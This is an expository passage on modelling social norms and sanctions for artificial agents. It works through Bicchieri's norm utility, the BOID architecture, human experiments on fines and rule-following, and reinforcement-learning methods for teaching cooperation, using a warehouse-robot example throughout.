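The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the cost depend on how much harm the violation does. She set out her function in *The Rules We Live By*, a book chapter from 2006. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, write it as

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = *π*ᵢ(*s*) − *k*ᵢ × max max {*π*ₘ(*N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ), *s*₋ⱼ) − *π*ₘ(*s*), 0}.

| Symbol | Meaning |
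|---|---|
| *s* | the joint strategy that the agents actually play |
| *U*ᵢ(*s*) | agent *i*'s utility, including its attitude to the norm |
| *π*ᵢ(*s*) | agent *i*'s material payoff |
| *k*ᵢ | agent *i*'s sensitivity to the norm, which is 0 or more |
| *j* | the agent that broke the norm, who may be *i* or somebody else |
| *s*₋ⱼ | the strategies of all agents except *j* |
| *N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ) | what the norm requires of *j*, given those strategies |
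| *m* | any agent other than *j* |

The first "max" runs over the combinations of the others' strategies for which the norm requires something of *j*. It is there for cases where it is unclear who broke the norm, and none of the chapter's examples need it. The second "max" selects the agent that lost most from the violation. The 0 ensures that a violation carries no penalty if nobody loses from it.

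In the chapter's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma, the norm requires an agent to cooperate if its partner cooperates and requires nothing otherwise. Applied to the warehouse, a robot that leaves its tool while its partner returns one costs the partner 12, because the partner gets −10 instead of 2. The violator's utility is therefore 10 − 12*k*. This is below 2 if *k* is greater than 2/3, so a robot with that much sensitivity prefers to return its tool to a partner that does the same. With *k* = 1 for both robots, the game becomes:

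| | Agent 2 returns | Agent 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 returns** | (2, 2) | (−22, −2) |
| **Agent 1 leaves** | (−2, −22) | (−5, −5) |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, in which mutual compliance and mutual deviation are both equilibria. The exploited robot gets −22 because the function also applies to victims. It gets −10, then loses another 12 because somebody broke a norm it cares about.

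This makes norm-followers cautious. With *k* = 1, a robot that can't tell what its partner will do returns its tool only if the probability that its partner will return its own is above 17/21, or about 81 per cent. If the robot disliked only its own violations, the threshold would be 5/9. For a milder prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the chapter says that a norm-follower will cooperate if the probability of meeting another norm-follower is above 1/2. But with the chapter's value of *k* = 2, the probability has to be above 5/7. A larger *k* lowers this threshold, but it always stays above 1/2.

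The expression in braces measures a loss from a reference outcome, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition of punishment does. Bicchieri's norm *N* determines the reference outcome, which is what would have happened if the violator had complied and everyone else had acted as they did.

The function gives sensible answers in the earlier problem cases. When two robots without a norm both leave their tools, neither has broken a norm, so the function counts no loss. A punishing agent that responds in kind to a violator doesn't break the norm, since the norm requires nothing towards a partner that leaves its tool. But if the punishing agent acts on a false report, it harms a partner that returned its tool, and the function counts the full loss of 12. Somebody still has to supply the norm, because the payoff table doesn't contain it.

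Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a later extension that instead compares what each of the other players gets with what that player expected at the start of the game. Players may be unsure which of several rules applies. Suppose a robot's partner returns its tool but thinks there is an even chance that the rule lets others leave theirs out at night. The partner then expects −4, so being exploited leaves it only 6 below its expectation. A robot with *k* = 1 would now leave its tool out, since 10 − 6 is more than 2. This may be realistic, as people often feel less guilty about disappointing somebody who expected little. But it also means that members of a group have less reason to behave better when everybody expects the worst.

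### When the norm applies

Bicchieri's agent follows a norm only if it knows that the rule applies to the situation and believes both that enough others follow it and that enough others think the agent ought to follow it. Bicchieri, Muldoon and Sontuoso (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, give the example of a large group of thieves joining an honest community. Once people stop expecting honesty from each other, they have no reason to be honest. By contrast, a respectful robot in Boella and van der Torre's sense would keep returning its tools to the end, even at −10 per meeting.

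The conditions help explain why the same person can follow a norm inconsistently. *The Rules We Live By* describes somebody who tips a waiter at a motorway diner he will never visit again, but not in a restaurant abroad. He faces no sanction in either place, and if not tipping always reduced his utility by the same amount, he would tip in both. On Bicchieri's account, he may be unsure abroad whether the rule applies or what people there expect of him.

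In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless thinks it is unsustainable to build norms out of what individuals prefer and expect, because this gives individuals' attitudes priority over norms. He takes Bicchieri's theory as his example. His objection matters less to a warehouse designer who writes down the rule before anybody arrives, because the designer can specify *N* without first asking the newcomers what they prefer.

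### Whether such an agent is still a utility maximiser

An agent with an internal penalty for breaking a norm still chooses whatever gives it the highest utility. If the shame of leaving a tool is a penalty of 9, but an urgent delivery makes leaving it worth 15, the agent leaves the tool, just as a selfish robot would pay a fine of 9. In Castelfranchi's terms, such an agent obeys to avoid an internal sanction, so its obedience is still only second best.

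A more damaging objection is that one can explain any behaviour this way. If a robot returns its tool, its inner cost must be above 8, and if it leaves the tool next week, the cost must have fallen. Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, acknowledges that one can easily explain any data by adjusting the utility function to reflect envy, altruism or a liking for equal shares. She asks for functions general enough to cover many experiments and specific enough to make predictions that could turn out false.

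The model is easier to test if the agent's inner cost of breaking the norm stays fixed across situations. If an unwatched robot returns its tool when leaving it would gain 8, but leaves it when the gain is 15, its inner cost lies between 8 and 15. It should then also return the tool when the gain is 6 and leave it when the gain is 20. If it leaves the tool for a gain of 6, the model is wrong, or at least the cost isn't fixed.

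Researchers can also measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Bicchieri, Muldoon and Sontuoso describe a method in which participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn money by matching the most common rating. Researchers then use these ratings to predict how other people will choose. They can also test whether people stop following a norm when their expectations of others change, as Bicchieri's theory predicts and a fixed taste for fairness does not.

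These replies answer the charge that the models can't be wrong, but they don't show that anyone calculates in this way, and Bicchieri doesn't claim that anyone does. *The Rules We Live By* presents her theory as a rational reconstruction and suggests that people often follow norms automatically, in response to situational cues. A person who normally tells the truth may never have considered whether he would lie if everyone else did.

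### Norms that are not weighed

Other models treat the norm as a restriction on the agent's options instead of weighing it against the agent's preferences. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report a utility function by Benjamin and colleagues that does weigh the two. The agent dislikes departing from its own preferred action and also from the one prescribed for its social group, so its best choice is a weighted average of them. A robot that prefers to drive at 3 metres per second under a limit of 1, and gives both equal weight, will drive at 2. If the robot instead treats the limit as a restriction, it considers only speeds up to 1 and chooses the best of those.

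A single choice cannot distinguish an agent that never considers breaking a norm from one with an enormous inner cost of breaking it, but the two can value information differently. Suppose a robot gains 8 from leaving a tool on nine days out of ten and 40 on the tenth, and can pay to learn in advance which kind of day it is. With an inner cost of 20, it would leave the tool only on the tenth day, for a net gain of 20, so the information is worth 2 a day to it. A robot that never considers leaving the tool would pay nothing. An inner cost above 40 would also make the information worthless, but only until somebody offered a gain larger than that cost.

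Many designs for artificial agents contain beliefs, desires and intentions. Castelfranchi argues that an agent needs a different architecture to treat duties properly, because a duty comes from outside the agent and so isn't a kind of desire. In 2001, Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues, including van der Torre, proposed BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires), an architecture with a separate component for obligations.

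Each component of a BOID agent contains rules of the form "if this holds, then conclude that". The agent starts from its observations and applies its rules in order of priority, keeping a conclusion only if it is consistent with those it already has.

1. A belief rule concludes that the robot cannot both return the drill and start the delivery at once.
2. An obligation rule concludes that it should return the drill.
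3. A desire rule concludes that it should start the delivery at once. This conflicts with the conclusions it already has, so the robot discards it.

The robot returns the drill because its obligations come before its desires, which makes it what Broersen and colleagues call a social agent. If its desires came first, it would be a selfish agent and start the delivery. The procedure doesn't depend on the value of the delivery, so the social agent returns the drill whether it loses 8 or 800 by delaying.

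A strict order also has a weakness, because some delays matter more than a drill. A designer can rank individual rules, putting one about fires above the one about tools, but only if he thinks of the fire beforehand. An agent that weighs costs can respond to an unforeseen emergency, provided its payoffs reflect the danger.

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to make the priority selective. Most reasons count for or against an action, but an exclusionary reason, as he called it, is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van. A friend argues that the order is a mistake, and the soldier replies that it isn't for him to decide whether the friend is right. The soldier thinks he shouldn't act on the friend's arguments, but he doesn't claim that the order outweighs them.

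An exclusionary reason may exclude only some considerations. Suppose the tool rule excludes the time a robot could save, but not damage to the robot. On Monday, leaving the tool would save time worth 25. On Tuesday, leaving it would let the robot avoid damage worth 15 from a leaking pipe.

| | Monday, time worth 25 | Tuesday, damage worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with an inner cost of 20 | Leaves the tool | Returns the tool |
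| Robot that excludes saved time | Returns the tool | Leaves the tool, if avoiding the damage is the stronger reason |

No single inner cost could produce the behaviour in the bottom row, since it would have to be above 25 on Monday and below 15 on Tuesday. A utility function that gives no weight to time saved by breaking the rule could fit the behaviour, but that only writes Raz's exclusion into the payoffs. Either way, somebody has to decide which considerations the rule excludes. It clearly should exclude a robot's hurry to make its next delivery but not a fire, while a nearly empty battery is harder to classify.

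## What experiments with people show about sanctions and compliance

Experiments have produced evidence that a fine can make people less obedient, and that a rule with no fine behind it can influence people who lose by following it. This suggests that people do not obey norms only out of fear of the sanction. Other experiments show that sanctions do change behaviour, and that people will pay to punish strangers, which a utility maximiser would not do.

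### The day-care fine

Boella and van der Torre's example of a fine that backfired comes from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents there collected their children late over 20 weeks. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four served as a control group. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

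| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose for a few weeks, settled at about twice the old level, and stayed there after the fine ended. Most parents were punctual throughout. The six centres had 202 children, so roughly 5 per cent of collections were late at the beginning and 11 per cent at the end.

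One explanation is that parents had been considerate towards the teachers until the fine turned extra care into something they could buy. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who set out to replicate the study, call this account "intuitively powerful". But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which every parent is selfish. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that the manager would eventually impose a serious one, such as excluding the child. By asking for only 10 shekels, she revealed that she was unlikely to do anything worse.

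For example, suppose a parent values being late at 15 and the place at 400, and thinks each late arrival carries a 5 per cent risk of losing the place. His expected loss from being late is 20, which is more than the 15 he gains, so he arrives on time. After the announcement he no longer fears losing the place, so he arrives late, pays the fine of 10 and comes out 5 ahead. When the fine ends he still doesn't fear losing the place, so he keeps arriving late and comes out 15 ahead.

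The selfish explanation also accounts more easily for how parents behaved after the fine was removed. If they had only been responding to a price, they should have become considerate again once the help was free. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, but say they cannot refute either account with their data.

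The study doesn't refute the assumption that people obey out of fear, but it shows what can happen when they don't know the punishing policy in advance, as Brafman and Tennenholtz assume they do. A warehouse manager who announces a small fine to newcomers who expected a ban could get the same result as the Haifa centres. If the other explanation is right, the model has a worse problem, because the fine changed what parents cared about, and a fixed payoff table cannot represent that change.

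Ten centres in one part of one city are a small sample, and the published counts don't show whether a few parents were late every day or many were late occasionally. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. When a French city later fined parents for late collection, lateness didn't increase the way it had in Haifa. The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, the city explained how lateness affected staff, and it could exclude children as a last resort. Any of these differences might be the reason.

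### Waiting at a red light with nobody watching

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments that come close to testing whether people would stop at a red light at three in the morning. Most of the 14,034 participants were online workers in the United States. Each moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and on to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth a dollar in total, and lost one every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds, but they could go through it at any time. The instructions stated that the fastest participants would earn the most and that the rule was to wait for green. Breaking the rule hurt nobody and carried no penalty.

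Of 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70 per cent waited at the traffic light. Of another 2,762 who first had to answer questions about how they would earn money, 58 per cent waited. The 58 per cent figure is better evidence because some people in the first group may not have noticed how much money waiting cost them. Following the rule cost participants about 48 per cent of their possible earnings. In a version with no traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent of 1,251 people complied, as did 60 per cent of 103 students in a laboratory in Nottingham.

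A selfish agent would never have waited. To find out why people did, Gächter and colleagues asked two further groups of about 160 people what they would do at different levels of compliance or disapproval among others. The share who chose to wait rose from 28.5 per cent when hardly anyone else was said to follow the rule to 56 per cent when nearly everyone was. More disapproval among others raised the share from 35 to 56 per cent. From these answers and those in a later replication, the researchers estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, and about 30 per cent follow it only if enough others follow it or disapprove of breaking it.

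The first group resembles Boella and van der Torre's respectful agents, and the second resembles Bicchieri's norm-followers. A model that contains only material payoffs cannot represent the second group, because other people's actions did not affect anyone's earnings. Sontuoso (2024) notes in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* that game-theoretic models of social norms therefore usually let an agent's utility depend on its beliefs about what others do and approve of.

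Gächter and colleagues also let participants watch up to six other circles, which repeated the moves of earlier participants. Of the people who did the task a second time without watching anyone, 77 per cent waited at the red light, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw six others go through it. In groups of two or more, a single violator reduced compliance by about eight percentage points, whereas watching only people who waited hardly increased it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise found that seeing violations leads to more of them. Violations can apparently spread among people even when they do not harm others.

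The last set of experiments added reasons to comply one at a time, with about 500 people in each condition. First, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then rule-breakers also risked losing all their earnings from the task. The last column shows results from separate groups, who again stated what they would do at different levels of compliance or disapproval.

| Condition | What maximises expected earnings | Share who waited | Share who would wait whatever others did or thought |
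|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | Going through | 55% | 27% |
| Violation cancels the donation | Going through | 61% | 39% |
| Donation and a 10% chance of punishment | Going through | 62% | 41% |
| Donation and a 90% chance of punishment | Waiting | 78% | 57% |

Waiting cost participants about half of their earnings, so breaking the rule earned more on average unless the chance of losing everything was at least about one half. A 10 per cent chance made almost no difference to compliance, as the utility-maximising model predicts, and a 90 per cent chance raised it by 16 percentage points. Sanctions therefore increased compliance roughly where the model predicts, but most participants already complied without them. The model also does not explain why 22 per cent broke the rule when they were almost certain to lose everything. Some may have been gambling. In the separate groups, 6 per cent said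 they would break the rule whatever others did.

One objection is that participants waited to please the experimenter, who had stated the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules do demand a certain behaviour, so this response is what they wanted to study. Their reply seems fair when an authority, such as the warehouse designer, announces the rule. It is less convincing for norms that emerge among equals, who have nobody in particular to please.

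### Changing the obligation but not the incentive

Unlike the traffic-light task, where everyone faced the same rule, *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) varied what a rule required while leaving the incentive to comply unchanged. The experiment used a public-goods game, which works like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of 108 students in Siena received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute any number to their group of six. Every contributed token paid 0.3 to each member, so it earned the group 1.8 but the contributor only 0.3.

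The rule required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. The computer checked each player with a probability of one in twelve. A checked player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, each contributed token therefore brought in another 0.1, whatever the minimum was. Contributing still lost the player 0.6 per token, so a utility maximiser would contribute nothing in all three sessions.

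| Required minimum | Average contribution | What players expected others to give | Average contribution across hypothetical levels of giving by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The minimum of 4 did not significantly change actual contributions, probably because most people already gave more than that. The minimum of 16 raised them by more than 6 tokens, partly because players expected more from each other. But expectations can't be the whole reason, because contributions also rose in the last column, where players stated what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others.

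Obligation has less effect over time. *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008) found that, in a repeated game, the required minimum contribution affected how fast contributions declined but did not prevent the decline. Raising the minimum unexpectedly brought only a temporary recovery. Later experiments (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) found that obligations had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and that obligations combined with incentives too weak to make contributing profitable supported high contributions. This differs from the Haifa day-care study, where adding a weak penalty made compliance worse. The penalty in Haifa may have removed a vague fear of something worse, which the laboratory players did not have.

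*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (2005) reports a public-goods experiment in which a law with mild sanctions failed to achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when the players chose the law themselves. Voting for the law led players to expect others to cooperate, and they tended to comply if they expected many others to do so. The warehouse designer can't count on this effect if he writes the law before the newcomers arrive.

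Galbiati and Vertova changed the required action (*α* in Boella and van der Torre's *O*ᵢ(*α*, *p*)) without changing the marginal incentive, and people's behaviour still changed.

### People who pay to punish

The best evidence that sanctions matter comes from public-goods experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In their *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), 240 students played in groups of four that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In half the rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and spend their own money to punish them, with each unit spent taking three units from the person punished.

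Contributions fell from round to round without punishment but rose with it. They jumped as soon as punishment became possible, which suggests that the threat itself had an effect. Even a small threat can be enough, since a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token and the other three members can deter this by spending just over 0.2 in total on punishment for each token withheld.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 84 per cent of players punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had contributed less than average. A utility maximiser would have spent nothing on punishing somebody it would never meet again. Many people are apparently willing to pay to punish, so their threats can be credible without Brafman and Tennenholtz's hardwiring.

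However, people don't only punish those who break the norm. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with students in 16 cities, but kept the groups together for ten rounds. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), they report that players in some cities often punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punishers. With punishment available, the average contribution ranged from about 6 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Some of the punishers may have been free riders taking revenge on people they suspected of having punished them. Punishment of this kind was more common where surveys indicated weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law.

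Antisocial punishment weakens deterrence in the same way as wrongful fines. A member who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12. If the group punishes free riders by 15, withholding doesn't pay. But if it also punishes full contributors by 5, withholding adds only 10 in punishment, less than the 12 gained, so a selfish member keeps the tokens. This can't happen in Brafman and Tennenholtz's calculations, because the designer decides whom the punishing agents target. A designer who relied on the participants to punish, as Fehr and Gächter did, would also have to find out whom they punish.

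### Punishment that states the norm

When players can only take money from each other, the person who loses it has to guess why. Outside the laboratory, people usually say what the offender did wrong. Andrighetto and Villatoro, in *The Normative Power of Sanction*, compared bare punishment with punishment that also tells the offender that a norm exists and that he has broken it. (They reserve the word "sanction" for the second kind.)

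In one simulation, 100 agents repeatedly met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. An agent got 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation. The cooperator could then reduce the defector's payoff by 3 or 5, depending on the run. An agent became less likely to cooperate when defection raised its payoff, and more likely to cooperate as the norm became more salient, meaning that the agent had more evidence that the norm mattered in its group.

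| | Bare punishment | Punishment that states the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the offender's payoff by 3 | Too weak to achieve cooperation | Achieves cooperation if at least 70 agents already hold the norm |
| Reducing it by 5: number of punishments | 37,757 | 31,221 |
| Reducing it by 5: total cost | 62,300 | 51,515 |
| After all punishment stops | Cooperation collapses sooner | Cooperation lasts longer |

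Punishment cost about 17 per cent less when it was combined with a statement of the norm than when it was used alone. Andrighetto and Villatoro report the saving as 20.93 per cent, but that figure is how much more punishment alone cost than the combination.

The simulation shows how adding a message that states the norm could make punishment less costly, but it is weak evidence that messages have this effect. Andrighetto and Villatoro gave punishment with such a message three times as much weight in the salience calculation as punishment without one (0.99 against 0.33), so the message's advantage was largely built into the model. They took the weights from psychological research on littering. Other settings, such as how many norm-related actions an agent must see before it recognises a norm, were provisional until experiments with people could supply better values.

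Andrighetto, Villatoro and colleagues later tested the idea on people in the laboratory. Their *Punish and Voice* (2013) reports that combining punishment with messages about the norm produced higher and more stable cooperation, at a lower cost to the group, than either did alone. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the experimenters could not set how strongly people responded to the messages.

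If punishment is defined as a difference in payoff, these two kinds of punishment are identical whenever they reduce the offender's payoff by the same amount. Boella and van der Torre's six conditions come closer to capturing the difference because they include a judgement, but that judgement affects a selfish subject only through the sanction that follows. In the experiment, hearing the judgement seems to have had an effect separate from that of the sanction.

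### From the laboratory to the warehouse

The sums in these experiments were small. Waiting for the green light cost a participant at most 60 cents, and we cannot infer from this whether somebody who gave up that much would also give up $60 or $6,000. The result may not apply to the designer of a commercial robot who could save hours of work every week by breaking a rule.

People may still comply when the stakes are higher, since higher stakes often come with a better reason for the rule. The traffic-light rule was deliberately pointless, and Gächter and colleagues suspect that respect for rules plays a larger part in ordinary life, where rules have meaning and people attach moral feelings to them. They also point out that the same respect can lead people to obey harmful rules.

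Time may matter as well. When participants did the traffic-light task three times alone, after answering the questions about earnings, 50 per cent waited the first time, 63 per cent the second and 59 per cent the third, so compliance did not wear off, at least over three attempts. Contributions did decline in Galbiati and Vertova's repeated game, where, unlike in the traffic-light task, other people's free riding reduced a player's earnings. The warehouse resembles that game, so its designer should probably not expect an unenforced rule to last, even if people controlled all the robots.

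There is no reason to expect the same percentages among artificial agents. Gächter and colleagues found that patient people and people prone to shame were more likely to wait, but the share of warehouse robots that respect the rule depends on what their designers chose. A designer who would wait at a red light himself may still program his robot to skip the return trip. His choice also affects every robot that runs his program. A hundred robots with the same selfish program will all leave their tools lying about as soon as that benefits them, while a hundred people will probably include some who always obey, some who follow the others and some who obey only if it benefits them.

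## Sanctions among learning agents and language-model agents

The designer of a learning robot chooses how it adjusts its behaviour to its payoffs, but whether it returns its tools then depends on the payoffs it meets. Brafman and Tennenholtz's threat works on a newcomer whose designer has read the punishing policy and calculated that breaking the law would not benefit the robot. Announcing the policy has no effect on a robot that starts out knowing nothing about the payoffs. That robot has to leave a tool lying about and be punished, probably more than once, before it changes its behaviour.

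Punishment also has to stop once a learner starts obeying, because the learner can discover that obeying earns more only if the punishing agents then treat it better. In the warehouse where 54 of the 100 other agents punish and never forgive, a learning robot that has left one tool out earns an average of −4.48 per meeting if it returns its tools from then on, and 1.9 if it keeps leaving them. The policy that was just harsh enough to deter a rational newcomer therefore trains a learner to keep breaking the law.

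### Training a learner to cooperate

Brafman and Tennenholtz study two agents that meet repeatedly. The controlled agent is a teacher that knows the payoffs, while the uncontrolled agent is a student that sees only the payoff it receives each time. The teacher can influence the student only through its own moves in the game.

Some games make this easy. If the wanted action pays the student more for at least one of the teacher's moves, the teacher can simply keep making that move. In other games, teaching is hopeless. For example, if the unwanted action always pays 5 or 6 and the wanted one pays 3 or −2, nothing the teacher does will make the wanted action look better. The prisoner's dilemma lies in between, and the experiments used these payoffs, with the student's listed first:

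| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Student cooperates** | (10, 10) | (−13, 13) |
| **Student defects** | (13, −13) | (−6, −6) |

Brafman and Tennenholtz measured success by the share of rounds in which the student cooperated, and did not count any payoff the teacher lost by teaching.

They showed that finding the best way to teach can be a Markov decision process, a standard type of problem in which a decision maker's actions affect which state comes next. Here the states are internal to the student, such as its current estimates of what each action is worth. This requires that the student's current state determine the probability of each of its actions, that its next state depend only on its current state and both agents' actions, and that the teacher know the current state. Known methods can then compute the best teaching policy, whose success rate is the upper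 limit on what any teacher could achieve with that student.

The simpler of the two learners, a "blind" learner, keeps one payoff estimate per action. After each round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with nine-tenths of the old value plus a tenth of the payoff. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it tries the other one. The second is a Q-learner, whose estimates also depend on both agents' last moves and on future payoffs, with each round weighted at 0.9 of the one before.

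| Teacher | Blind learner | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Close to 100% cooperation at temperatures of 1 or below | Too large to compute |
| Tit-for-tat | Poor | Almost 100% at temperatures above 3 |
| A copy of the student | Up to about 80% at low temperatures | Better than tit-for-tat only at very low temperatures |

Tit-for-tat fails with the blind learner because the student can associate the punishment with the wrong action. The student defects, receives 13 and raises its estimate of defecting. The teacher retaliates in the next round. If the student cooperates in that round, it receives −13 and lowers its estimate of cooperating. If the student cooperates in a steady share *p* of rounds, defecting looks better to it than cooperating by 7 − 4*p*, which is at least 3. The best policy avoids this by using the student's estimates to predict its next move. Ideally, the teacher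 matches the student's move in the same round, so the student compares 10 for cooperating with −6 for defecting. At high temperatures the student's moves are too random to predict, and even the best policy does worse.

The Q-learner can connect a punishment with what it did one round earlier, so tit-for-tat works as reward and punishment. Brafman and Tennenholtz derived a rough test for whether it will succeed. Let the student's payoff be *a* when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect, and let *γ* be its weight on the next round. Tit-for-tat should succeed if

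*a* + *b* + *γ*(*a* + *c*) > *c* + *d* + *γ*(*b* + *d*).

In their trials with various payoffs and weights, almost all students cooperated in fewer than 20 per cent of rounds when the left side was smaller than the right. When the left side was larger by more than 8, most cooperated in over 65 per cent of rounds, but when it was larger by 0 to 8, the test was a poor predictor of cooperation. With *γ* = 0.9, the left side is larger by 27.8 for the payoffs in the table and by 11.3 for the original warehouse game. A warehouse robot with *γ* below about 0.48 would fail the test, because it gives too little weight to later punishment.

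The student also has to keep experimenting. When the temperature fell over time, as it usually does in such systems, tit-for-tat did worse than a second Q-learner. Brafman and Tennenholtz think this happened because the student spent most of its time at low temperatures, when it seldom tries anything new.

A lack of experimentation can also keep a student compliant after the pressure ends. In another experiment, two agents push a block, and each would rather the other pushed hard. While the teacher pushes gently, the student, a blind learner, gets 2 by pushing hard and 1 by pushing gently, so it learns to push hard. The teacher then starts pushing hard as well. The student now gets 3 by pushing hard and could get 6 by pushing gently, but when the teacher timed the switch well, the student kept pushing hard most of the time. A utility maximiser that knew the payoffs would have started pushing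 gently at once. The student presumably carried on because it rarely tried pushing gently, and each try closed only a thousandth of the gap between its estimate and the payoff it received.

### Estimating what a partner gained by defecting

In most environments, no action is labelled "defect". A robot that turns left may be taking a detour or stealing someone's drill. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat for such environments.

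1. Before the game, it trains against a copy of itself under two kinds of reward. When each copy receives the sum of both payoffs, they learn a cooperative policy. When each receives only its own payoff, they learn a defecting policy.
2. During the game, it compares each of its partner's actions with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each action, assuming that both agents cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average payoff is a debit.
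3. It adds up the debits and cooperates as long as the total stays below a threshold.
4. Once the total crosses the threshold, it calculates how many turns of defection would cost the partner more than the debit, multiplied by a safety factor *α* greater than 1.
5. It defects for that many turns, clears the debit and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In symbols, the debit for action *a* in state *s* is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *π*ᶜ(*s*)), where *π*ᶜ is the cooperative policy and *Q* is the partner's expected total payoff if everyone cooperates after the action. The number of defecting turns *k* must satisfy *V*(cooperate) − *V*(defect for *k* turns, then cooperate) > *α* × debit, where *V* is again the partner's expected total. (The main text prints the two values in reverse order, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

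The cooperative policy is the reference outcome in both calculations. In the warehouse game, it has both robots return their tools.

| | Partner's payoff in the reference outcome | Partner's actual payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner leaves its tool while the agent returns its own | 2 | 10 | benefit of 8 |
| Each turn of defection that follows | 2 | −5 | punishment of 7 |

These are the benefit and punishment in Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition, and the algorithm makes the punishment outweigh the benefit. If *α* is 1.1 and the robots don't discount the future, the loss must exceed 8.8, so two turns are enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating if permanent cooperation is worth sufficiently more to it than permanent defection. In the warehouse, this condition is 7/(1 − *δ*) > 8/*δ*, or *δ* > 8/15, the same threshold as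 for two robots that never forgive.

The designer also has to choose this reference outcome, because the game doesn't determine it. Lerer and Peysakhovich chose the policy with the largest sum of payoffs. They consider this choice natural for symmetric games but say other settings may need a different one, in which case a designer can train the cooperative policy on another objective.

Measuring violations by their value to the partner, rather than by checking its actions, avoids punishing harmless deviations. A partner that returns its drill by an unusual route gains nothing from it, so its debit is 0 and cooperation continues. But the debit does not include the agent's losses, so a robot that smashed a drill for no benefit to itself would also have a debit of 0, and this algorithm would never punish it.

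They tested the algorithm in a game called Coins, where two players collect coins on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The table shows average payoffs, including those of an unforgiving strategy that defects forever after any action the cooperative policy would not have chosen.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff against a copy of itself | Partner's payoff if it always cooperates | Partner's payoff if it always defects |
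|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Unforgiving | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 65 | 32 |

The partner earned more by cooperating than by defecting only when it played against the new algorithm. The unforgiving strategy did about as badly as constant defection because it treated every harmless difference as a violation. In a version of the video game Pong where a player loses 2 points whenever its opponent scores, two agents using the new algorithm lost an average of 2 points each, while two selfish agents lost 7 each.

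Lerer and Peysakhovich then tested whether their agent could teach a partner to cooperate. In Coins, an untrained selfish learner came to cooperate when its partner used the new algorithm, but learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated or always defected. They could not repeat this in Pong, where their training method was unstable. The algorithm also requires an agent to know its partner's payoffs and simulate the game. A warehouse robot may be unable to meet these requirements when it encounters an unfamiliar agent.

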